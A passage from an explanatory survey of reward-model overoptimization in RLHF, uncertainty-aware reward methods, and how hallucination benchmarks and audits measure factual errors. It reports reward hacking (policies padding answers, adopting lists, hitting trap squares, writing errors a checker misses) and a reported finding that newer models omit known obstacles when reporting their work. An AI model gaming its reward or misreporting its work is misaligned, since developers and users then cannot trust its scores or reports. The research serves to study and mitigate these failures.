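gold score = d × (a − c × ln d), where d = √KL

The constants a and c depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it trained on. With a = 1 and c = 0.4, for example, the gold score is 1.0 at a KL divergence of 1, peaks at about 1.8 near 20, and falls to 0.8 at 100.

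A KL penalty didn't solve the problem in these experiments, because it raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score. Methods that skip the reward model, such as DPO, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score.

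### What ensembles prevented

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores:

- **Mean.** If one member greatly overrates an answer, the average can still be high enough for the policy to exploit.
- **Worst case.** The reward is the lowest score. This works as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer.
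- **Mean minus a multiple of the variance.** Answers lose reward when the members disagree about them.

The two cautious rules reduced reward hacking. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) later reported a similar benefit from an ensemble that needs less compute, with three scoring heads on one language model.

Coste and colleagues used synthetic labels. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less favorable conclusion. They pretrained five copies of T5, a language model, at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five separate times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size. These models were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, the highest-scoring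 answer differed more than half the time.

When a single reward model of the largest size chose among sampled summaries of Reddit posts, its choice beat the original policy's summary 85.3% of the time. An ensemble that shared one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and a more diverse ensemble, with five separate pretraining runs, raised it to 90%. The rule for combining scores mattered less, though the mean was usually the best or close to it and the worst-case rule was generally inferior.

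In reinforcement learning, overoptimization was most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles of separately pretrained models. But PaLM 2, which wasn't trained on the reward models' preference data, detected more overoptimization than a larger T5 reward model that was trained on it. An evaluator trained on the same preferences can therefore miss some overoptimization.

Even the best ensembles didn't prevent several kinds of reward hacking. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were in list form, compared with roughly half of the trained policy's answers. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the posts. The ensemble members all scored these features highly, so combining their scores didn't help. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can measure uncertainty well on borderline cases but underestimate it far from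 the training data, where all the members may make the same error.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure with a more direct measure of correctness. A group of language models judged a policy's solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward given by the judges kept rising.

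### Five responses to an uncertain score

When a reward score is uncertain, the developer can subtract a penalty from it, use the lowest of several scores, discard the example, give it less weight in training, or ask a person to judge it. *RewardUQ* cites six studies that penalize uncertain examples and two that filter them out.

The table applies these options to the earlier ensemble of four reward models. Their scores averaged 2.4 for the false answer about the Alder Street bridge (A), with a variance of 0.31, and 1.4 for the true answer (B), with a variance of 0.19.

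| Response | Reward of A (false) | Reward of B (true) | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the mean | 2.40 | 1.40 | Favors A |
| Subtract the variance | 2.09 | 1.21 | Favors A |
| Use the lowest score | 1.90 | 0.90 | Favors A |
| Halve the pair's weight | 2.40 | 1.40 | Favors A, half as strongly |
| Discard the pair if the intervals overlap | – | – | None |
| Ask a person to check the date | – | – | Favors B |

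All four ensemble members prefer the false answer, so neither pessimistic score changes the ranking. Discarding the pair prevents the harm but doesn't supply the missing information, which can only come from checking the answers.

An uncertainty penalty can also help when the developer isn't training a policy. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies one to best-of-N sampling by choosing the answer with the highest value of score − λ × uncertainty, so a larger λ makes the choice more cautious.

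### One formula for pessimism

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules from Coste and colleagues are versions of one formula. They start from a distribution p of possible rewards for an answer, such as the scores from an ensemble. An imaginary opponent may replace p with a more pessimistic distribution Q, but pays b × KL(Q ‖ p) for doing so. The effective reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

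effective reward = minimum over Q of { average of r under Q + b × KL(Q ‖ p) }

To find the minimum, let Z be the average of e^(−r/b) under p, and let Q* be p multiplied by e^(−r/b) and divided by Z. Q* gives more weight to low rewards. Substituting Q* into the expression and rearranging gives

average of r under Q + b × KL(Q ‖ p) = b × KL(Q ‖ Q*) − b × ln Z

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The minimum therefore occurs at Q = Q*, and

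effective reward = −b × ln E[e^(−r/b)]

where E is the average under p. The choice of b leads to the familiar rules:

- **Large b gives the mean.** When r/b is small, e^(−r/b) is about 1 − r/b. The logarithm of its average is then about −E[r]/b, and multiplying by −b leaves E[r].
- **Small b gives the worst case.** The lowest of K scores dominates the average, so the formula comes to about r_min + b × ln K, which approaches r_min as b shrinks.
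- **Bell-shaped (Gaussian) rewards give the mean minus a multiple of the variance.** If the mean is μ and the variance σ², then ln E[e^(−r/b)] = −μ/b + σ²/(2b²), so the effective reward is exactly μ − σ²/(2b).

Suppose b is 1 and the rewards are Gaussian. An answer with a score of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 gets 2.0 − 2.25/2 = 0.875. A second answer with a score of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4 gets 1.6 − 0.16/2 = 1.52. The second answer now ranks higher, as it does whenever b is below about 2.6.

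The same paper derives an optimistic formula, b × ln E[e^(r/b)], from a Bayesian argument without an opponent. This formula would raise the uncertain answer's score to 3.125 and the other's to only 1.68. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify a penalty. The argument for a penalty is that training will push the policy toward answers the reward model overestimates.

### How small b can be

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting b to the coefficient of the KL penalty in training, so the developer has one less number to tune. They also allow a multiple of that coefficient, which may be necessary in practice. For example, one of the factuality runs described earlier used a KL coefficient of 0.001. With b that low, the Gaussian rule would subtract 80 points from the answer with a standard deviation of only 0.4.

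The Gaussian rule also fails when an ensemble's scores fall into two groups. Suppose eight of ten members score an answer at 3 and the other two score it at 0. The mean is 2.4 and the variance is 1.6.

| b | Exact formula | Gaussian rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.80 |

At b = 0.25, the Gaussian rule gives a reward lower than any member's score, which the exact formula can't do. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian rule for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when b is small. But a variance estimated from five members has a typical error of about 71%, so the penalty is very uncertain. Their paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test whether the formula produces better policies.

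### Uncertain answers in a GRPO group

A penalty changes the score before GRPO compares the answers. Pan and colleagues, whose reward model predicts an interval for each answer, change the advantage instead of the score. In their example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, but a long one full of bold type and repeated buzzwords scores 20 and raises the average of the four answers to 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66.

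Their remedy, called Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling, has four steps:

1. Divide the width of each answer's 90% interval by 1.645 and treat the result as the standard deviation of the noise in its score.
2. Subtract the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores. What remains, S, estimates how much the answers really differ. If the result is negative, S is set close to zero.
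3. Give each answer a weight of S / (S + its noise variance).
4. Multiply the weight by (score − group mean) / √S to get the new advantage.

The table fills in the example with invented scores for the other two answers and invented noise levels.

| Answer | Score | Noise (standard deviation) | GRPO advantage | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, brief tip | 8.0 | 1 | −0.15 | −0.33 |
| Weaker tip | 5.3 | 1 | −0.56 | −1.22 |
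| Poor tip | 2.7 | 1 | −0.95 | −2.07 |
| Long, padded answer | 20.0 | 12 | +1.66 | +0.19 |

The method removes most of the reward for the padded answer. But the good tip still has a negative advantage, because the group mean includes the score of 20 at full weight. The weights can't change that sign because they are never negative. If the mean used the same weights, it would be about 5.6, and the good tip's advantage would be positive.

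The first step also overstates the noise. It divides the full width of the 90% interval by 1.645, which gives twice the correct standard deviation, because a 90% interval on a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide.

In the test on three preference datasets described earlier, their reward model explained slightly more of the variation in ratings than the best competing method: 54.3% against 52.7% on HelpSteer, 79.4% against 77.0% on UltraFeedback, and 98.5% against 95.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF. They also claim less reward hacking in the abstract, but their experiments don't include a policy trained with the new advantages, and they leave a broader evaluation of such training to future work.

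### A higher price for uncertain changes

In the talk *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Gopalan (2024) described ten reward models trained separately on the same data. They gave noticeably different scores to the same answer to a question about Superman. He proposed keeping the policy from moving far in directions where the reward model's scores are uncertain.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply the KL penalty for each answer by the variance of its reward. The same increase in probability then incurs a larger penalty for an answer with an uncertain reward than for a familiar one. In the ideal solution, training multiplies an answer's original probability by e^(r/σ²), where r is the reward and σ² is its variance, and then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. This formula omits a constant in the exponent that sets the overall strength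 of the penalty.

That ratio depends on where zero is on the reward scale. In the earlier example, the multipliers are about 2.4 for the uncertain answer (2.0/2.25 = 0.89) and 22,000 for the more certain one (1.6/0.16 = 10). If the developer subtracts 3 from both scores, which doesn't change the Bradley-Terry probabilities, the multipliers become 0.64 and 0.00016, and the method favors the uncertain answer. The developer therefore has to choose the zero deliberately, for example by setting it to the average score of the original policy's answers.

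Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with their version for each of seven combinations of policy and reward model. The average reward was statistically the same under both methods, but the results varied less with their version. The table shows, for three of the combinations, how often a policy ended up worse than the one it started from.

| Policy | Source of reward | Ordinary PPO | Variance-aware PPO |
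|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ten trained reward models | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |

The method made a bad run less likely without making the typical run better. It helped less when the uncertainty was similar for all answers. In the Gemini and DeepSeek experiments, the language model gave a range of scores for a text's aesthetic value. The researchers used the middle of that range as the true reward, so these results are not evidence about accuracy.

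### Reward discounting in a grid world

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports a 93.6% reduction in reward hacking. The figure comes from a simulated agent moving around a 10 × 10 grid, with no language model involved. Reaching the goal pays 10 points, and the grid also contains trap squares that pay points but work against the true objective. The agent discounts its estimated value for each move:

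discounted value = value / (1 + λ × U)

where U combines disagreement among the agent's own value estimates with disagreement among three simulated annotators. Visits to the traps fell from about 4,290 with a standard method to 274. The average observed reward fell from 166 to 1.2, partly because the agent no longer collected points from the traps. But reaching the goal pays 10, so the low average may also mean that the agent often failed to get there.

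The simulation also made the traps easier to detect, because one annotator gave highly variable rewards specifically on the trap squares, and this variation signaled uncertainty to the agent. Real raters may agree with one another about a fluent false answer, in which case their rewards might not signal any uncertainty.

In a more informative comparison on a smaller grid, measuring both kinds of disagreement without using them to discount rewards lowered trap visits only from 16.2 to 13.5, while the full method brought them close to zero. Singha also tested simulated walking robots, but these experiments provide no evidence about hallucination either.

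### Asking for the labels that would help

The methods described so far limit the damage from an uncertain reward. New labels can remove the uncertainty itself, if the developer chooses well which answers to have labeled.

In the earlier maritime-law comparison, two members of the ensemble predicted 5% and two predicted 95%. If the developer treats the members as equally plausible and a rater prefers the first answer, the members that predicted 95% become 19 times as credible as the others, and the combined prediction rises from 50% to about 90%. A label for the two emails would leave their combined prediction at 50%, because every member predicted 50%. The developer should therefore choose comparisons on which the members disagree, not just any with a combined prediction near 50%.

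The Laplace method of Cercola and colleagues, described earlier, can be used to select comparisons for raters to judge. These comparisons should include recent answers from the policy, since training may have made its answers unlike any the raters saw earlier.

Raters who are told to look up the bridge's opening date can correct the reward model's mistake, while those asked only for a preference may reinforce it. Hahami and colleagues mention a cheaper alternative from 2026 that sends uncertain cases to a stronger language model. That model could also be wrong, so it helps most when it has evidence the reward model lacks.

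### What pessimism costs

A penalty for uncertainty lowers the reward for good but unusual answers. Suppose the policy correctly answers a question about maritime law, and the reward model scores the answer at 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. "I don't know" scores 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, because it appears many times in the reward model's training data. With b = 1, the correct answer falls to 0.875 and the abstention only to 0.98. The policy would then learn to abstain on questions it can answer correctly, because the reward model is uncertain about the answers.

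Also, if the measured spread includes differences of taste, the casual email will always lose reward even though nothing is wrong with it.

The penalty has no effect when every answer to a prompt is equally uncertain, because subtracting the same amount from each score leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged. It also does little to correct a bias that all members of an ensemble share. Duan and colleagues argue that uncertainty penalties treat only the symptoms of a problem that lies in the features the reward model relies on.

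### Preference scores and false claims

Nearly all of this evidence concerns reward scores. Gao and colleagues measured quality with a gold reward model, Pan and colleagues measured how well ratings were predicted, and Banerjee and colleagues compared policies by their rewards. The GSM8K experiment measured whether answers were correct, but only in mathematics. None of these studies tested whether an uncertainty penalty changes how many false claims a policy makes.

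Eisenstein and colleagues came closest to measuring hallucination in their third task. They trained a policy to write summaries that agreed with the source article, using reward models that judged whether the article supported the summary. Those judgments are an automatic measure of one kind of hallucination. Ensembles of reward models improved the results only slightly, and pretraining the models in an ensemble separately made little difference.

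The summaries also became shorter and contained fewer numbers, whether the reward came from a single model or from the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the reward models rewarded the same simple strategy of writing very little. A developer who tests an uncertainty penalty should therefore count how many correct details disappear, as well as how many false ones.

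## Testing whether the gains hold

Most of the gains described so far were measured by the methods' own developers, who also chose the questions, the checker and the definition of a hallucination. An outside evaluator should examine the definition first, because it can change which model seems better.

### Three error rates from the same answers

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions.

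| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong | 25 | 10 |
| Abstained | 5 | 30 |
| Errors as a share of all questions | 25% | 10% |
| Errors as a share of attempts | 26% | 14% |
| Errors as a share of questions not answered correctly | 83% | 25% |

Model B does better on all three shares, but by very different margins. The ranking of models can also depend on which share is used. A third model with 90 right answers, 9 errors and 1 abstention would have a lower error rate than model B on the first two, but its rate on the last would be 90%.

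Published studies use all three definitions. Wei et al. reported TruthRL's errors as a share of all questions. He et al. measured accuracy among attempted questions, and the remainder is the error rate among attempts. The figures for the binary reward were shares of the claims the model made, so they also exclude anything it left out. AA-Omniscience, a factual recall test run by the company Artificial Analysis, uses the third definition, and news reports often quote its "hallucination rate".

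That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, which differs from the share of its answers that are wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the test, reported a hallucination rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-5. But Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-5. These figures imply that Haiku answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%. Leaving partly correct answers aside, they also imply that the two models' answers were wrong about equally often, 58% of the time for Haiku and 56% for GPT-5.

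The rate can even get worse when a model improves. If model A learned the answers to the five questions it had declined, it would have 75 right answers and the same 25 errors, but its hallucination rate would rise from 83% to 100%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In this case, model A's net score would rise from 45 to 50, the same as model B's.

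### How the recall tests are built

Jackson and colleagues used a program built on language models to write questions from authoritative publications on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The program revised or removed ambiguous questions. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The final questions have short, exact answers that usually only an expert would know.

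The model has no search tools and is instructed to answer only if it is confident. A second language model then assigns one of four grades. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, an answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. A reply that the model would need to look it up counts as not attempted. Since a partially correct answer loses no points, a model can also avoid penalties by being vague.

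In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the original 6,000 questions with a set of 3,000. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it dropped questions that had become too easy and 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected others. GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the original paper used. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

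SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short questions on subjects from science to television. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cuts these to 1,000, corrects wrong reference answers and improves the instructions for the language model that grades the responses. Wrong reference answers matter most for good models, because a model that gives the correct answer gets marked wrong. Small gains are harder to detect with the smaller set, because a score near 50% on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 on 3,000.

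The questions in these tests are not a representative sample of what people ask. *AA-Omniscience* covers specialist knowledge. The recall part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) starts with questions that interest many users and have answers supported by Wikipedia, but keeps only those that are difficult for models. A 20% error rate on such a test therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of everyday answers are wrong.

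Accuracy on short answers is also weak evidence of accuracy on long ones. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper that introduced SimpleQA, leaves open whether improvements in short answers carry over to long ones. One-line questions could not reveal, for example, that the biographies lost most of their correct facts after offline training.

### Testing against supplied documents

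A grounding benchmark gives a model documents and checks whether its answer agrees with them. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 does this for legal work. The model receives case files and produces documents such as memos, which three judge models check against a list of requirements and the source files. The score for a task is the share of judges that mark every requirement as met, so it is 0.67 if two of the three do. A single material hallucination, such as an invented citation, reduces the score to 0.

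This is a sensible rule for a law firm, but the score mixes hallucination with incomplete work. Suppose two models each hallucinate in 30% of tasks. If one satisfies the judges in 20% of the remaining tasks and the other in 40%, their overall scores are 14% and 28%.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, passed this benchmark at more than twice the rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Without the number of tasks each model failed because of a hallucination, the claim doesn't show which one hallucinates less.

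Some document benchmarks don't test grounding. In GDP.pdf, models answer questions about long professional documents. The judge gets the answer and one requirement at a time, but not the document, so an invented detail that no requirement mentions would go unnoticed.

### Knowledge and abstention in current models

Artificial Analysis publishes both a net score and the percentage of right answers for AA-Omniscience. Subtracting the net score from the percentage of right answers gives the percentage of wrong ones. The table shows this percentage for models from late 2025 onward, using results published on different dates. "At most" marks models that weren't among the three most accurate, so only an upper limit is known.

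| Model | Question set | Net score | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 13 | 53% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 33 | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 20 | 57% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Original | 44 | At most 65% | At most 21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 43 | 65% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 43 | 67% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% |
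| Claude Opus 5.5 | v1.1 | 48 | At most 66% | At most 18% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 54 | 59% | 5% |

In the first pair, the gain came almost entirely from abstention. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* put Gemini 3 Pro at 13 points, with 53% of questions answered correctly. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis had Gemini 3.1 Pro at 33 points. The newer model answered hardly any more questions correctly, and in Artificial Analysis' March results it was slightly behind, at 55% against 56%. But it made about 18 fewer errors per hundred questions.

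OpenAI's models improved in both ways. GPT-6 Astra's net score is 24 points higher than GPT-5.5's. At most 8 of those points can come from more right answers, so at least 16 come from fewer errors. Since errors fell by more than right answers rose, Astra must also have abstained or given partial answers more often.

Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, shows no net-score gain over Fable 5 on the original questions. It gave about two more right answers per hundred and two more wrong ones, based on the August and early September results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. It scored three points higher on the new questions than on the original ones, so scores from different versions of the test should not be compared. Artificial Analysis also labels the Claude Fable and Opus 5.5 results as using a fallback, so another model may have supplied some of the answers.

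Gemini 4 Carbon leads the new version, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its accuracy isn't among the top three, but it follows from the net score of 54 and the hallucination rate of 11%. If c is the share of right answers, the share of wrong ones is 0.11 × (1 − c), and

c − 0.11 × (1 − c) = 0.54

which gives c = 0.59. Carbon therefore answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly, and abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 had about 9 more right answers per hundred questions and 17 more errors. Carbon is the better choice if an error does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

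People easily confuse these measures, as the press coverage shows. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) described Carbon in its headline as the model least likely to hallucinate, apparently because it had the highest net score. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a hallucination rate of 4%. Its net score wasn't in the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. On the older version, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model and must have declined to answer nearly everything it didn't know.

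Most of the points Carbon missed were for questions it didn't answer, although Tom's Hardware also took the score of 54 out of 100 as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable. When Carbon gave a definite answer, it was wrong only about 7% of the time, on questions chosen to be difficult.

### What developers disclose

These results show that current models can be much better at declining to answer than those of a year earlier, but not why. A developer might have rewarded abstention, trained on more data, changed the instructions or done all three.

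Public documents give outsiders little detail about how deployed models were trained. According to its contents list, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about one page on data and training. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the corresponding part of the system card for Anthropic's latest models under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary". The improvement in deployed models is therefore consistent with rewards for calibration and abstention working at scale, but it isn't evidence that any particular reward works.

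The hallucination chapter of the GPT-6 Astra card lists only one test, which uses cases flagged by users. These real cases are valuable, but they can exaggerate progress. Suppose an old and a new model are each wrong on 10% of questions, and their errors are unrelated. If users flag the old model's errors, the new model will be right on 90% of the flagged questions even though it is no more accurate overall. A fair comparison would also include questions that the old model answered correctly.

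A recall test can also miss other ways a model gives a false impression. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A model could omit obstacles more often and still improve its score on AA-Omniscience.

### When the checker is wrong

Every figure above depends on an automatic grader. Grading short answers is fairly easy, since the grader only has to compare two short texts. Jackson and colleagues chose their grader because it agreed with manual grading more closely than three alternatives did, but they don't say how often it disagreed.

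Checking long answers and citations is harder. People disagreed with o3-mini on about a fifth of the pairs sampled for *RAG-Reward*, and GPT-4o rejected most of the correct citations in *CiteGuard*. These results come from different tasks, and neither can be used as the error rate for another checker on another kind of text.

A developer who knows a checker's error rates can correct for them. Let d be the share of false claims that the checker flags and f the share of true claims that it flags by mistake. Then

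true error rate = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

Suppose a checker flags 20% of the claims from a policy before training and 12% afterwards, and that people find d = 80% and f = 5% for the old answers. The true error rate before training was (0.20 − 0.05)/0.75 = 20%. The rate afterwards depends on whether the checker still catches as many errors:

| False claims caught after training | True error rate after training |
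|---|---|
| 80% | 9% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 40% | 20% |

In the last row, the policy makes as many errors as before but has learned to write them in a way that the checker misses. Testing the checker once, on the old policy's answers, would not reveal this, so people have to check answers from both policies.

Judges may also favor text that resembles their own. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis that repeated tests of 50 published traits on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the traits had mostly disappeared, but newer models preferred their own writing more strongly than older ones did. The analysis was published in a blog post and was not peer reviewed. Artificial Analysis uses panels of judges from three companies in some of its tests to reduce this bias.

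### Audits of assistants in use

The same analysis found that new models almost never cite an academic work that doesn't exist. If this holds up, it removes the citation error that is easiest to detect. But a real reference may still fail to support the claim, and several references may trace back to the same source. Zhao and colleagues found this second problem in a third of the answers they audited from Tencent's search assistant.

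The total number of errors can also rise even as errors per answer fall. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, told *Nature* that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is an unusually thorough audit of chatbots' answers to everyday questions. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its staff checked the responses by hand for accuracy, use of sources, timeliness, consistency and balance. The answers were reliable on many questions, and none repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive topics. But the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, ignored differences among the UK's four nations, or named their sources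 inconsistently.

TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the audit, names the assistants as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and gives examples:

- Asked when England last won a major football tournament, several models correctly gave 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, on some days and 2022 on others.
- On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.
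- Gemini reported 12,210 small-boat arrivals in the first half of 2026. It had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316, which left the arrivals of 1 August in the result.

In the last example, a system could cite a correct source for both numbers and still give the wrong answer. The first example shows the weakness of asking each question only once, since a model that is right on six days out of seven would look perfect in most one-day tests.

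Full Fact's approach has the opposite weakness. It collected about 1,540 answers per assistant by asking the same 22 questions on 70 days, and all the questions were chosen for a British audience. The audit is good evidence that certain failures happen in deployed systems, but weak evidence of how often they happen on other subjects.

### A procedure for judging a claimed gain

To test a new reward, a developer needs a comparison policy that starts from the same model and trains on the same questions for just as long, with only the reward changed. Otherwise, the developer would credit the new reward with every effect of training. The developer can then carry out these steps in order, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources.

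1. Score the answers with a verifier that training never used. Otherwise the developer may conclude that the policy became more accurate when it only learned what one verifier accepts. The new verifier should also have learned from different data, so that it doesn't share the first one's blind spots, as happened in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

2. Test on subjects that were absent from training. A policy can appear to recognize the limits of its knowledge when it has only learned which of its training questions are hard. He and colleagues' models, for example, nearly always met their confidence targets on HotpotQA but missed them badly on SimpleQA Verified. Some of the questions should also concern facts that have changed recently.

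3. Report coverage and detail next to the error rate. This guards against mistaking silence for knowledge. For short questions, the developer can ask again and require an answer every time. Suppose model B then gets 11 of its 30 abstentions right and model A gets 1 of its 5. Both now have 71 right answers, so B knows no more than A but is better at declining. For long answers, the equivalent is to count the correct claims as well as the false ones, and to remove claims that don't address the question.

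4. Measure general ability on tests that played no part in choosing the policy. Without this step, a developer may believe that the gain cost nothing, as a test on mathematics alone would have suggested for the warm-up before RLCR. A score that decided when to stop training can't also serve as independent evidence that the policy kept its abilities.

5. Repeat the training several times with different random seeds. A single good run may be luck. If results typically vary by 2 points from run to run, the difference between two single runs varies by about 2.8 points, so a 3-point lead means little. With five runs of each method, the average difference varies by only about 1.3 points, and the same lead becomes fairly convincing. Testing one trained model repeatedly doesn't replace this. Jackson and colleagues found that ten repetitions hardly changed a model's score, but that measures the stability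 of the test and not of the training.

6. Have people check a random sample of claims from both policies, without knowing which policy wrote them. This prevents the developer from treating the verifier's verdicts as the truth. The sample has to include claims that the verifier passed, and the checkers should be free to look beyond the cited page, since the page may be wrong. Small gains need large samples. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 12% to 9% with 80% probability takes about 1,600 independent claims from each policy. Claims in the same answer are often right or wrong together, so it helps to spread the sample over several hundred answers. At the $4 per answer that Chen and colleagues at Meta estimated, checking 400 answers from each policy would cost $3,200.
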